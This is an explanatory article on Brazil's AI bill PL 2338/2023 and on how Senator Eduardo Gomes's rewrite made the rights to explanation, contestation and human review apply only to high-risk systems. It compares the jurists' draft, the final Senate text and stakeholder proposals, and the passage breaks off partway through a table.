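# Rights of People Affected by AI in Eduardo Gomes's Bill for Brazil (PL 2338/2023)

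## The bill and Eduardo Gomes's part in it

PL (*Projeto de Lei*) 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill that would set general rules for artificial intelligence. One chapter would give rights to people affected by AI systems, including those who never use the systems themselves, such as a job applicant whose CV is ranked by an employer's software. A commission of legal experts wrote the first version for the Senate in 2022. Senator Eduardo Gomes rewrote it in 2024 so that some of the rights still applied to all AI systems and the others only to high-risk ones. The Senate passed his version on 10 December 2024. The bill is not yet law and has been in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Brazil's Congress, since March 2025.

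Gomes is a senator for Tocantins, a northern state, and belongs to the Liberal Party (PL), the party of former president Jair Bolsonaro. He influenced the bill as its rapporteur. In Brazil's Congress, a rapporteur studies a bill for a committee, recommends approval or rejection, and advises on each amendment. The rapporteur may also offer a substitute text, a full rewrite that replaces the original if the committee adopts it. None of this takes effect without a vote, so a rapporteur has to bargain to get a text passed.

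Senators filed 198 amendments to the bill in committee. The transcript of the committee's last meeting on it, Senado Federal's *24ª* (2024), shows that Gomes recommended accepting 27 in full and more than 50 in part. He rejected the rest, except for four that their authors had withdrawn. Senators then filed 45 more for the Senate floor debate and withdrew 14. Gomes advised against the other 31, and none passed.

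### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up the commission of jurists to turn three earlier AI bills into one text. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur. According to Gomes's *Parecer* (2024), the report he wrote for his committee, the jurists worked from 30 March to 7 December 2022. They heard 54 speakers at twelve public hearings, received 103 written submissions and produced a report of more than 900 pages, along with a draft bill. Pacheco introduced a bill that largely followed this draft, and the Senate registered it as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023. It had 45 articles in nine chapters. The second chapter covered the rights of affected people, after the definitions and principles and before the rules on risk.

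Gomes had other models to choose from. The Chamber had already passed PL 21/2020, whose ten articles covered principles, guidelines and the division of work among public bodies, but not individual rights. In November 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes proposed replacing Pacheco's entire bill with a 22-article text that also had no chapter on the rights of affected people. Gomes adopted parts of Pontes's text but kept the jurists' chapter on those rights as his starting point.

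He did this work in the temporary committee on artificial intelligence (CTIA), which the Senate created on 15 August 2023. Senator Carlos Viana chaired it, and Gomes received the bill on 23 August. By February 2024 the Senate had grouped the bill with nine other AI bills, which his report also had to address. The following sequence of texts comes from the Senate's procedural record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, and, for the April meeting, Senado Federal's *Resultado da 15ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024).

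| Date (2024) | Gomes's text | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | Preliminary text | Gomes presented it for the committee's information |
| 7 June | First formal report, with a substitute text | The meeting due on 12 June fell through |
| 18 June | New report and substitute | Senators asked for time to study it; the committee called more hearings |
| 4 July | Revised substitute | The committee put off its vote on 9 July |
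| 28 November | Revised substitute | Senators filed 49 more amendments by 3 December |
| 3 December | Revised substitute | The committee moved its meeting to 5 December |
| 5 December | Last revision | The committee approved it |
| 10 December | The same text, with a drafting change to article 44 | The Senate passed it |

The April text was provisional. Developers, lawyers and other experts had until 9 May to comment on it, according to *Senate Commission Presents Substitute For Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a note by the law firm KLA Advogados. The text already relied on sorting AI systems by risk, with companies assessing their own systems first.

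The committee discussed how to do that sorting at the extra hearings in early July. Most speakers at the 1 July hearing on risk categories came from business: the software industry's association, the national industry confederation (CNI), an AI trade body and a start-up founder. No digital-rights group was listed to speak that day. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition of more than 50 Brazilian digital-rights organisations, spoke the next day, as did a trade-union lawyer and Reporters Without Borders.

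The bill stalled a week later, when Viana announced on 9 July that there would be no vote until the committee had cleared up the text point by point. He said he preferred to wait until after October's municipal elections, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024). Brasil de Fato, a left-leaning news outlet, blamed a failed attempt at a committee vote on lobbying by technology companies and the CNI, and on resistance from right-wing senators. Viana's stated reason, that the bill needed deeper discussion, is compatible with that account. Gomes did not bring a new version to the committee until 28 November.

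In his last revision, Gomes took the AI systems of internet applications off the high-risk list, calling the earlier entry too generic and citing freedom of expression. He also changed the preliminary assessment, in which a company or public body classifies the risk of its own system, from a duty to a good practice. He refused to close the high-risk list, so regulators could still add to it. He also stated, as his earlier reports had not, that he had accepted parts of six amendments in changing the bill's scope and article 6, on the rights of people affected by high-risk systems.

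The committee approved the resulting text on 5 December by symbolic vote, which does not count individual votes, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Comissão sobre inteligência artificial aprova regulamentação* (2024). Brasil de Fato (2024) attributed the outcome to an agreement among the party groups. Gomes thanked supporters that included the banking federation, São Paulo's industry federation, broadcasters and CDR. Five days later the full Senate adopted the text, with four senators recorded against it: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta.

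### Three levels of risk, and who owes duties to whom

The bill sorts AI systems into three groups by purpose. It prohibits systems of "excessive risk", such as those meant to produce child sexual abuse material and those public authorities use to score people's social behaviour and decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets access to services. High-risk systems are lawful but carry extra duties, and they include uses in hiring, the courts and the safety of critical infrastructure. All other systems come with lighter duties and a shorter list of rights. The same language model can therefore be high-risk when it ranks job applicants and fall into the third group when it drafts advertising copy.

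The bill places the duties on "AI agents", its term for the companies, public bodies or people that develop, distribute or deploy an AI system. The term does not refer to autonomous programs. If an employer buys ranking software from a vendor, the vendor is an agent as developer and the employer is an agent as deployer. Both owe duties to the applicants, who are the affected persons, though the applicants may never have dealt directly with the vendor or its software. Agents also have duties to the state, such as reporting serious incidents. Existing regulators would supervise their own sectors, and a central authority would cover economic activities that have no regulator.

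### Article 20 of the data protection law

Brazilian law already provides some of this protection. Article 20 of the general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018, known as the LGPD) gives people the right to request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing of their personal data, if those decisions affect their interests. It expressly covers decisions that build a profile of someone as a worker, consumer or borrower. On request, the organisation must also clearly explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision, except where this would reveal trade secrets. If it withholds information on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the processing for discrimination.

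The word "solely" limits the right considerably. If an employee makes the final decision after looking at a score, the organisation can argue that Article 20 does not apply. The article is also weak because it does not require a person to carry out the review. A lender could apparently answer a complaint by running the application through software again.

When the LGPD became law in August 2018, Article 20 originally gave a right to review "by a natural person", meaning a human being. President Michel Temer deleted those words on 27 December 2018, days before leaving office, through Provisional Measure 869, a decree with immediate legal force that Congress must later confirm. Congress tried to restore the human reviewer in 2019 while turning the measure into permanent law. It added a paragraph to Article 20 that required a natural person to do the review, but let the data protection authority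 adjust the requirement to the nature and size of the organisation or the volume of data it processed.

President Bolsonaro signed the rest of that statute, Law 13.853, on 8 July 2019 but vetoed the paragraph. He argued that human review would make the business models of many companies, especially start-ups, unworkable. He said it would also hinder credit-risk analysis, which would in turn affect the supply of credit, inflation and monetary policy. The veto stood, and because the LGPD's main provisions took effect only in September 2020, Brazilians were never able to use the right in its original form.

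If PL 2338/2023 passes, Article 20 of the LGPD may still matter most for credit, which was the main concern in the veto. The Senate's text gives a right to human review only for high-risk systems. Pacheco's 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high-risk. Gomes's version did not, and he rejected an amendment by Senator Alessandro Vieira that would have restored it. Unless regulators add credit scoring to the list, or treat a given loan as an essential service, a borrower whom an algorithm turns down might have little more to rely on than the review the LGPD already offers.

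A separate bill on the rights of consumers who deal with AI could also bring back human review of automated decisions. It cleared a congressional committee on science, technology and innovation in June 2026, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). It too still needs further votes.

### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent PL 2338/2023 to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Its new rapporteur there is Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressives (PP) deputy from Paraíba, who is as free to propose a rewrite as Gomes was. He works with a special committee led by Luísa Canziani. The committee's programme, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), provided for hearings from June to September 2025, followed by Ribeiro's report, a debate and a vote.

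The hearings took place more or less as planned. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation that analysed them, counted twelve between 20 May and 30 September. The later steps have fallen behind schedule, and the committee was still running seminars in late November. *Informação Técnica*, by Carneiro and Fernandes, summarises one held in Fortaleza on 24 November 2025.

A vote looked possible in June 2026, when Sobreira (2026), in *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda*, listed AI among the main items of the week in Congress. Two days later, on 9 June, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled it out. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that Motta did so because Ribeiro had not finished his report, other business was blocking the Chamber's agenda, and Motta wanted to talk to the Senate first.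 Any change the deputies make sends the bill back to the Senate, which must accept or reject the change, so an early understanding between the two houses would lower the risk of the Senate undoing Ribeiro's work.

By mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October general elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Ribeiro kept his role during the campaign; PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) still described him as rapporteur on 25 August. On 1 October the Chamber was discussing the bill with 37 other proposals attached, as Senado Notícias reported in *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). News coverage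 up to early December 2026 mentioned neither a vote nor a published text from Ribeiro, so the version the Senate passed in 2024 remains the one to read for the rights of affected people.

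## How the rights came to depend on risk

The jurists and Gomes both sorted AI systems by risk. In the jurists' draft, a high-risk label gave the company or public body behind a system extra duties, such as carrying out an impact assessment, but people had the same six rights against any system. Gomes made some of those rights depend on whether the system was labelled high-risk.

Article 5 of the jurists' draft, which the law firm Campos Thomaz Advogados translated into English in *Bill of Law No. 2.338/23*, listed rights to prior information, explanation, contestation, human participation in decisions, non-discrimination and privacy. A person could contest an output or ask for human intervention only if the output had relevant legal effects or a significant impact on his or her interests, but the right to explanation had no such threshold. Article 11 required a human to have the final say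 on decisions that were hard to reverse or could endanger someone's life or physical safety, whatever the system's category.

The final Senate text, in the English version from Campos Thomaz, divides the rights between two articles. Article 5 gives everyone affected by AI the rights to information, privacy and non-discrimination, whatever the system's degree of risk. Article 6 adds the rights to explanation, contestation and human review, but only for people affected by a high-risk system. Gomes's text of June 2024 falls between the original bill and this final version.

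| Right | Jurists' draft | Gomes's June 2024 text | Final Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | All systems | All systems | All systems |
| Privacy and data protection | All systems | All systems | All systems |
| Non-discrimination | All systems | All systems | All systems |
| Human participation in decisions | All systems, depending on context | All systems, depending on context and risk | No separate right |
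| Explanation | All systems | High-risk systems and those with relevant legal effects | High-risk systems |
| Contestation | Outputs with relevant legal effects or significant impact | High-risk systems and those with relevant legal effects | High-risk systems |
| Human intervention or review | Outputs with relevant legal effects or significant impact | High-risk systems and those with relevant legal effects | High-risk systems (review only) |

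The table has seven rows for six rights because the jurists treated human intervention as part of human participation. Gomes separated the two in June and later dropped the right to participation, though human supervision remains among the bill's general principles.

The split seems to go back to Gomes's first, preliminary text of April 2024. In comments sent to Gomes on 8 May, the consumer association Idec (2024) objected that this text gave stronger protection only to people affected by high-risk systems or systems with relevant legal effects, and asked him to unify the rights. The June text kept both conditions. It defined relevant legal effects as negative legal consequences for fundamental rights and freedoms, and left out the jurists' alternative, a significant impact on someone's interests.

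By 28 November only the high-risk trigger remained. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) compared the November and December versions and found the same rights chapter in both. In December, Gomes credited six amendments for changes to Article 6 and the bill's scope. They came from Marcos Pontes and Marcos Rogério, both of his own party, and Laércio Oliveira of the Progressives. Gomes did not say what he had changed in the article, but removing the legal-effects trigger may have been one of the changes.

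### Gomes's reasons

In his June report, Gomes made a general case for regulating AI by risk. He wrote that many uses, such as spell-checkers, antivirus programs, spam filters and most video games, are trivial and need no specific rules, while others, such as selecting students or deciding who gets public benefits, call for more care. He wanted to protect people without unnecessarily hindering useful technology.

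He used a similar argument to reject an amendment by Senator Styvenson Valentim that would have limited AI to assisting human decisions. He wrote that some systems have to work without a person, such as electrical protection equipment that must act faster than anyone could react. The committee attached another version of the report to its agenda for 2 July, Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024). That version also cites the federal audit court's warning that excessive or premature regulation could harm innovation.

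These are reasons for treating systems differently, but Gomes did not apply them to the rights. In his June report, he listed the "rights-based approach" among the features he had kept from Pacheco's bill, but did not mention that some rights no longer covered every system. He did not explain this change in his statement to the committee on 5 December either. He rejected an amendment that would have added a condition for using the rights that apply to high-risk systems, saying the existing conditions were already balanced.

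Gomes's examples justify only part of the change. Under the jurists' draft, someone could in principle have demanded an explanation of why a spam filter had blocked a message, and the provider would have had fifteen days to answer. A legislator could reasonably want to narrow that right. The case for narrowing the rights to contestation and human review is weaker, because the jurists had already limited both to outputs with serious effects, which would have excluded nearly all the trivial uses Gomes listed. The people who lose these two rights are mainly those seriously affected by uses that the high-risk list does not cover.

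### Fewer systems, more outputs

Some people gain from the change. The right to contest covers fewer systems, but it covers more of what those systems produce, because Article 6 has no test of significant effects and applies to predictions and recommendations as well as decisions. Suppose an employer's software gives a worker a middling performance score that does not alter her pay or position. Under the jurists' draft, she could have contested the score only by showing that it significantly affected her interests. She would not have to show this under the final text, because assessing workers' performance is a high-risk use.

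The gain is probably modest. Article 14 exempts AI that does not influence the result or that performs only a narrow procedural task, so the employer might argue that the score had no influence. Article 23 also keeps the old test for public bodies. It requires them to guarantee human explanation and review of decisions that have relevant legal effects or significantly affect someone's interests, but only when they use high-risk systems.

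### Who classifies a system

Under the final text, a wrong classification can in practice deprive people of three rights, whereas under the jurists' draft it would have left their rights intact. It therefore matters a good deal who classifies a system and who checks the result.

In law, the category depends on how an organisation uses a system, not on the system's label. An employer that ranks applicants with AI owes them an explanation even if it has never assessed its software. But applicants have to know this, and the final text makes it harder to find out. The jurists' draft required suppliers to carry out a preliminary assessment of every system before release. Suppliers had to document the assessment if they concluded the system was not high-risk, and they risked penalties if it was fraudulent, incomplete or untrue. Gomes's June text kept the duty, extended it to deployers and required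 AI agents to keep their records for five years.

The final Article 12 leaves the assessment optional. An AI agent that carries one out may get priority when it seeks a conformity assessment, a check that its system meets the law's requirements. Gomes told the committee that he had relaxed the rules to respect and encourage economic freedom, according to the Senado Federal's transcript.

A sectoral authority can ask an AI agent to carry out an assessment or hand over an existing one. The central authority can reclassify a system after giving notice and hearing the agent's defence, and it can order an impact assessment. These powers could correct many mistakes, but only if a regulator knows about the system.

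A developer or deployer that believes its system is not high-risk can make that case in a petition to the sectoral authority. The bill's articles on classification provide no such petition for affected people, who would have to rely on the general right in Article 11 to defend their rights before an administrative body or a court. The final text also requires only high-risk agents to tell people how to exercise their rights, whereas the jurists' draft required all agents to do so. Someone who receives no such notice cannot tell whether the company judged its system to be low-risk or never considered the question.

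### What the high-risk lists include

The jurists' list of high-risk uses had fourteen entries, and the final list has twelve. Gomes also attached conditions to many of the entries he kept. Medical applications, for instance, are high-risk only if they pose a significant risk to people's physical and mental integrity.

| Use of AI | Jurists' draft | Gomes's June 2024 text | Final Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|
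| Credit scoring | High-risk | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| Recommending online content | Not on the list | High-risk if large-scale and designed to maximise engagement | Not on the list |
| Biometric identification | High-risk | High-risk only for recognising emotions | High-risk only for recognising emotions |
| Managing workers | High-risk, including the allocation of tasks | High-risk, including the allocation of tasks | High-risk, without the allocation of tasks |
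| Selecting and assessing students | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk if the system is decisive |

Although other changes weakened the list, Gomes moved systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime from the high-risk category to the prohibited one. His final high-risk list still includes an overlapping entry on administrative authorities that profile people to predict offences, so the boundary is unclear. He also prohibited live biometric identification in public spaces, with broad exceptions for policing.

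In his June report, Gomes rejected a proposal by Carlos Viana, the committee's chair, to take credit scoring off the high-risk list. Gomes wrote that it undeniably had important consequences for people and should remain high-risk, but the text attached to his report left it off the list. It was already missing from the April text, as Idec had pointed out a month before the report. The omission could have started as a drafting error, but Gomes later rejected an amendment that would have corrected it.

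Idec argued for treating credit scoring as high-risk by citing Ramon Vilarino's research on Serasa Experian, one of Brazil's main credit bureaus, whose algorithms used the first three digits of people's postcodes. Vilarino found an 83% correlation between these digits and where non-white people lived. Under the final text, a borrower would still have the right to non-discrimination, but would find it hard to detect such a proxy without an explanation of the score.

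The jurists had not listed online content as high-risk. Gomes added it in June, warning that recommendation systems on large platforms could skew political debate and enclose people in groups that repeat the same ideas. He removed it in December after amendments from Marcos Rogério, Mecias de Jesus and Izalci Lucas. He also deleted risks to the integrity of information and to the democratic process from the criteria that regulators can use to add high-risk uses. Regulators could still add a recommendation system on other grounds, such as harm to children's development, but it would be harder to add one for its effect on politics, which had been Gomes's concern in June.

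### A refused refund

A shop's AI tool might refuse a shopper a refund on headphones she returned because it predicts from her purchase history that her claim is fraudulent. Neither high-risk list mentions refunds, so any change in her rights comes from the new structure.

Under the jurists' draft, the shopper could have asked for an explanation, including the main factors behind the refusal and the data the tool had used. She could also have contested the decision and requested human intervention if the refusal had relevant legal effects or significantly affected her interests. The draft did not define either phrase. She could reasonably have argued that the refusal qualified because it denied her money she might be legally owed, but the shop could have replied that the sum was small. The June text would have made all three rights harder to claim, because she would have had to show a negative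 legal consequence for her fundamental rights or freedoms.

Under the final text, a customer whose refund is refused by an AI tool has no right to an explanation, to contest the refusal or to human review, unless regulators decide that refund tools are high-risk. She does have the right to know she is dealing with AI, to have her personal data protected and not to suffer unlawful discrimination. She can also still pursue the refund under consumer law.

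Because the tool decided alone and used her personal data, the LGPD also lets her request a review, though not necessarily by a person, and an explanation of the criteria. If an employee had clicked to approve the decision, even this right could be in doubt. The jurists' draft would have closed that gap, since its rights did not depend on a decision being fully automated.

### What industry and rights groups wanted

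Business groups objected mainly to the cost and extent of regulation. Congresso em Foco's *Comissão do Senado vota regulação da inteligência artificial nesta terça* reports that companies feared excessive regulation and that resistance to liability for content also delayed the bill. Gomes responded by changing provisions that raised costs for business and by directing the governance duties at high-risk systems.

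Zanatta and Rielli write that Gomes met requests from the industry confederation, the CNI, by removing protections for workers, including provisions on mass layoffs. They opposed such changes. Gomes told the committee that the CNI had indicated "convergence" with his text. None of these accounts includes a claim that the idea of dividing the rights came from industry. But a shorter list of high-risk uses now reduces companies' obligations to individuals as well as to regulators.

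Data Privacy Brasil, for which Zanatta and Rielli wrote, accepted the compromise. Two days before the committee vote, its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024) backed the November text as an attempt to balance innovation and fundamental rights, despite setbacks for workers. Zanatta and Rielli then urged both houses to pass the December version. They recalled that in 2021 and 2022 much of the private sector had wanted a law of principles with no risk rules. Compared with that, even a divided list of rights was a success. The organisation also had a stake in the bill, since its co-director Bruno Bioni had contributed to the jurists' commission.

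Idec wanted transparency, information and explanation for every system, and asked Gomes to put contestation and human supervision back into a single list of rights. It argued that protection tied to high risk or legal effects depends on how someone later interprets those terms, which creates legal uncertainty. This is a fair criticism of the April text, but it also applies to the jurists' test of significant impact. Idec avoided this problem with its other argument, that data protection and consumer law already give people rights to information regardless of a product's risk.

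In May 2024 the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) and its allies responded to Gomes's April text. They objected to the use of facial recognition in public security and to permissive rules on autonomous weapons, and asked him to restore part of the jurists' high-risk list (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024). By August 2025, when the bill was in the Chamber, the coalition had set out a fuller position for the deputies. Its *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* accepts that rights should vary with risk but proposes two large changes. People would have a right to human participation in the decisions of all systems, and the Article 6 rights would apply wherever someone showed danger or actual harm, whatever the system's risk category. The coalition argues that nobody can reliably predict the harm that low- and medium-risk systems will cause.

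In a companion briefing on risk, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asks the deputies to make the preliminary assessment compulsory again and to return credit scoring and content recommendation to the high-risk list. The coalition argues that a compulsory assessment would not hold back research, because the bill already exempts systems still in testing or development. It also argues that regulators could simplify or waive the assessment for small firms.

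The coalition's proposals would keep less of the grading by risk than the coalition suggests. Its wording for Article 5 includes human review as well as participation, so human review would no longer depend on risk. The rights to explanation and contestation still would, except in cases of danger or harm. That exception could help the shopper, who lost money, but she might need the explanation to show that the tool was at fault.

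## Rights that apply to every AI system: information and non-discrimination

Article 5 of the final Senate text gives everyone three rights. The right to privacy and data protection relies mainly on the LGPD, while the rights to information and non-discrimination depend more on the bill's own wording, which Gomes changed for both.

The right to information concerns the fact that an organisation uses AI, whereas an explanation concerns one particular result. If a company used AI to rank job applications, a notice saying so on its careers page would be information, but an applicant placed 212th out of 300 would need an explanation to learn why the software ranked them there.

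### From seven items to one

Article 7 of the jurists' draft listed seven things that people had a right to know before contracting for or using an AI system. The final Article 5 requires only information about people's "interactions" with AI, including that these are automated (both articles as translated by Campos Thomaz Advogados). Parts of the other items remain elsewhere in the bill, mostly as duties for high-risk systems.

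| Item in the jurists' Article 7 | What remains in the final text |
|---|---|
| Automated nature of the interaction and decision | Article 5 keeps it for the interaction |
| General description of the system, its outputs and their consequences for the person | No equivalent notice; the public conclusions of a high-risk system's impact assessment may cover some of it |
| Who operates the system, and the governance measures | For high-risk systems, transparency about governance policies |
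| The roles of the system and of humans | For high-risk systems, internal documentation of human supervision |
| Categories of personal data | Left to the LGPD |
| Measures for security, non-discrimination and reliability, including accuracy | For high-risk systems, tests, bias measures and the public conclusions of the impact assessment |
| Other information set by regulation | The central authority can make rules on what organisations publish about their use of AI |

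The remaining provisions are less useful to an individual than the original list. A job applicant who wants to know what a hiring system does would have to look for its impact assessment in a public database, and the published version can leave out trade secrets. The central authority could use its rule-making power to restore more of the list, but that depends on a future regulator.

Two smaller changes also weaken the notice. The jurists wanted organisations to publish the complete information and add icons where appropriate. The final text requires standard icons but makes other formats optional, so a symbol on a screen might be enough. Gomes's April 2024 text still gave a right to prior information, but he later removed the word "prior". The final version does not say when people must receive the information, so a company could perhaps argue that a notice delivered with the result complies.

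The final text exempts systems used "solely and exclusively" for cybersecurity and cyberdefence, an exception missing from the April text. There is an obvious case for not telling an intruder which software monitors the network. The exception looks narrow, because a bank's tool that both blocked intrusions and scored customers would not qualify.

In May 2024, Idec asked Gomes to restore the whole of Article 7. It argued that consumers can't check or contest what an algorithmic system does unless they know that it exists and what its consequences may be. Gomes did not restore the article's seven-item list. Requiring all seven items for a spell-checker would have been excessive, but the final text omits the two that probably matter most to an affected person, the likely consequences and whether a human takes part, even though both could usually be explained in a couple of sentences.

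Article 19 gives people more information than the jurists had proposed. It requires AI systems of any risk level that generate text, images, audio or video to include an identifier showing where the content came from. This helps someone who comes across a synthetic video without dealing with the system that made it.

### Cameras that read emotions

Article 7 of the jurists' text had a separate rule for systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits. Anyone exposed to one had to be notified in the place where they were exposed. A shop whose cameras guessed customers' moods, for example, would have needed something like a sign at the door.

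The final text's chapters on rights, risk and governance contain no such rule. They classify emotion recognition as high-risk, so the shop would have to assess the system's impact and the conclusions would be public, though few customers would look them up before going in. Article 5 would also require the shop to give customers general information, but it is unclear whether walking past a camera counts as an "interaction".

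The jurists' draft had a similar weakness outside its special rule. It required information to be given before "contracting or use", which Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for CDR, pointed out could exclude people who do neither, such as a borrower whose bank profiles her. They proposed extending the right to anyone who interacts with a system or whose personal data it processes. Gomes's wording covers only people who interact with a system. A court could still read it broadly, because the bill's definition of affected people includes those affected indirectly. On a narrow reading, job applicants might have no right to know that software had ranked them.

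### What CDR asked the deputies to add

In its 2025 briefing on rights, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked the Chamber to add a right to information about a system's capabilities and limitations. This would restore, in general terms, some of what the jurists' list had covered. Instituto Alana's *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024), a submission to Gomes from a children's-rights organisation, had already proposed the same words, citing the OECD's principles on AI.

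CDR also wants organisations that use people's information to train, improve or validate AI to tell them so clearly and prominently, and to let them refuse. It bases this on people's control over their personal data, which the LGPD recognises, and on consumers' right to information. The final text already lets copyright holders prohibit the use of their works in AI development, with exceptions such as non-commercial research. It gives no equivalent right to people whose messages or photographs a company uses for training, although the LGPD may offer some protection.

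CDR wants the right to cover research, testing and development, but Article 1 excludes these activities from the bill until a system reaches the market. The deputies would have to amend Article 1 as well, or the new right would conflict with it.

CDR's other request concerns vulnerable groups, such as children, older people and people with disabilities. The jurists wanted systems intended for these groups to be designed so that people could understand how the systems worked and what their own rights were. The final text requires such systems to be transparent throughout their life cycle, to use simple language suited to people's age and cognitive capacity, and to take account of their best interests. Much of this wording closely follows Instituto Alana's proposal. Gomes left out Alana's requirement that people actually be able to understand the system and exercise their rights, which the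 jurists had also included in substance.

Both versions apply only to systems "intended" for vulnerable groups. A reading app for children falls within the rule, but a general chatbot that many children use may not. CDR would extend the rule to every system that affects these groups. That would cover the chatbot, along with a very large number of other systems, because the bill also counts social, ethnic and economic conditions as sources of vulnerability. Using plain language for everyone would be a modest burden, but a duty to consider the best interests of every vulnerable group a product might affect would be much vaguer.

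### From a ban to a right of correction

Both texts define discrimination as a distinction, exclusion, restriction or preference that, because of personal characteristics, has the purpose or effect of denying people rights on equal terms. Discrimination is direct when the rule itself uses the characteristic, as when software gives women lower scores because they are women. Indirect discrimination comes from a rule that looks neutral but puts some people at a disadvantage.

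The jurists gave examples of personal characteristics, including race, gender, age, geographic origin and socioeconomic class. Gomes's April text included them, but the final version does not. Since the list was only illustrative, its removal should not exclude anyone. Still, a person disadvantaged by having a postcode in a poor area would have found it easier to cite "geographic origin" than to argue that where they live is a personal characteristic.

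The jurists' Article 12 prohibited organisations from using AI systems that "may lead to" direct, indirect, illegal or abusive discrimination. It specifically mentioned discrimination resulting from sensitive personal data, from disproportionate effects on a group or from apparently neutral criteria that made a vulnerable group worse off. The final text has no counterpart to this article, but it gives people a right not to suffer "unlawful or abusive" discrimination and a right to have such biases corrected.

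The ban could have stopped a system before it harmed anyone, while a right to correction is more useful once someone has found a bias, which is hard to do from outside. The final text still has some preventive rules. Those responsible for high-risk systems must take measures against discriminatory bias, and a public body must stop using a high-risk system if it cannot eliminate or substantially reduce the risks found in the impact assessment. Regulators can also suspend any system as a penalty for breaking the law.

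Idec called the loss of Article 12 a significant step backwards and the short clause that replaced it in April timid. It asked Gomes to restore the article in full. It also argued that organisations should stop using a system if they could not correct its bias or if it was too opaque to check. Gomes did not restore Article 12, and the duty on public bodies only partly meets Idec's second demand. Private companies have no matching duty to withdraw a biased system on their own initiative.

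### When a neutral rule counts as discrimination

Gomes also changed the definition of indirect discrimination. The jurists' definition covered any neutral rule that disadvantaged a group, unless the rule had an objective or reasonable and legitimate justification. The final definition covers such a rule only if the rule is itself "abusive or unlawful".

The April text, which came between the jurists' version and the final wording, was badly drafted. It kept the form of an exception but excused any rule that was not "abusive and unlawful", so, read literally, a rule had to be both to count as discrimination. The final wording is better for claimants because a rule need only be one or the other, but it is narrower than the jurists' version.

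The change may affect who has to prove what, though this is an interpretation, as the bill does not settle the point. In Brazilian civil procedure, claimants normally prove the facts on which their right depends, and defendants prove the facts that defeat it. A defendant would raise a justification, and the jurists' Article 12 required it to be "demonstrated". Once abusiveness is part of the definition, the claimant may have to prove it. She would then need to know why the organisation adopted the rule and whether it served any purpose, which is information the organisation usually holds.

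Article 37 of the final text would reduce the problem in claims for damages by requiring the judge to reverse the burden of proof if the victim is in a weak position, or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. But the article deals with civil liability, so it may not help someone who asks a company to correct a bias or complains to a regulator. The judge would also have no definition of "abusive" to apply, because the bill does not give one.

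The rights groups paid little attention to this change. Idec's proposed definition in May 2024 kept the April phrase "abusive and unlawful". Idec asked only that indirect discrimination cover individuals as well as groups, since someone might be singled out for persecution. The final text refers to "the person or groups affected". Instituto Alana reviewed the April text clause by clause and suggested no change to either definition. CDR's 2025 proposal leaves "unlawful or abusive" in Article 5.

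The reasons for the change are also unclear. In his June report, Gomes (2024) thanked contributors from Idec and CDR to the banking federation and the technology association Brasscom, but did not explain the new wording or say who had asked for it. None of these documents contains an industry argument for it. One possible argument is that most selection criteria affect some groups more than others, and companies would not want to justify each one. Another is consistency with the LGPD, which already prohibits processing personal data for "unlawful or abusive" discriminatory purposes.

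### A filter for career gaps

Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for jobs at a company whose software rejects anyone who has spent more than a year out of work in the past five years. The rule does not mention sex, but it removes 90 women and 20 men, largely because more of the women had stopped work to look after children.

Under the jurists' draft, a rejected woman could have used those figures to show a disadvantage, and the company would have had to justify the filter. It might have succeeded if the job required a licence that lapsed after a year away, but it would have struggled if the job was stacking shelves. If the company had no good justification, Article 12 would have prohibited it from using the filter.

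Under the final text, the same figures would probably not be enough, because the woman would also have to argue that the rule was unlawful or abusive. She could argue that it was unlawful because Law 9.029 of 1995 prohibits discriminatory hiring practices based on sex or family situation, but the company could reply that it had considered neither. To show that the rule was abusive, she would want evidence that career gaps do not predict poor work. The company or its software vendor is more likely to have that evidence, so the outcome could depend on whether a judge reversed the burden of proof.

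The job applicant could at least find out about the filter by asking for an explanation, because the bill treats hiring as a high-risk use. If a shop's software used a similar rule to deny a customer a discount, the customer would have no right to an explanation.

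## Rights that apply only to high-risk systems: explanation, contestation and human review

Suppose a woman applies for a benefit for low-income families and a public agency's AI system refuses her. The system counted her brother's wages as part of her income because an old record lists him as a member of her household, but he moved out a year ago. She wants to know why the agency refused her, to object, and to have a person decide.

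Both high-risk lists cover systems that assess who is eligible for public assistance, so she has all three rights under either text, but the texts differ in how much each right gives her. The deputies could still narrow the list. One proposal published by the Câmara dos Deputados would exclude "suspension of services" authorised by law from this entry. The exclusion may be meant for services cut off over things like unpaid phone bills, but its wording could also cover an agency that suspends a benefit it has been paying.

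### Asking why

Article 8 of the jurists' draft, as translated by Campos Thomaz Advogados, let people ask for the criteria, procedures and main factors behind a particular result. It also listed five things the explanation had to cover.

| Required by the jurists' Article 8 | What the claimant could have learned |
|---|---|
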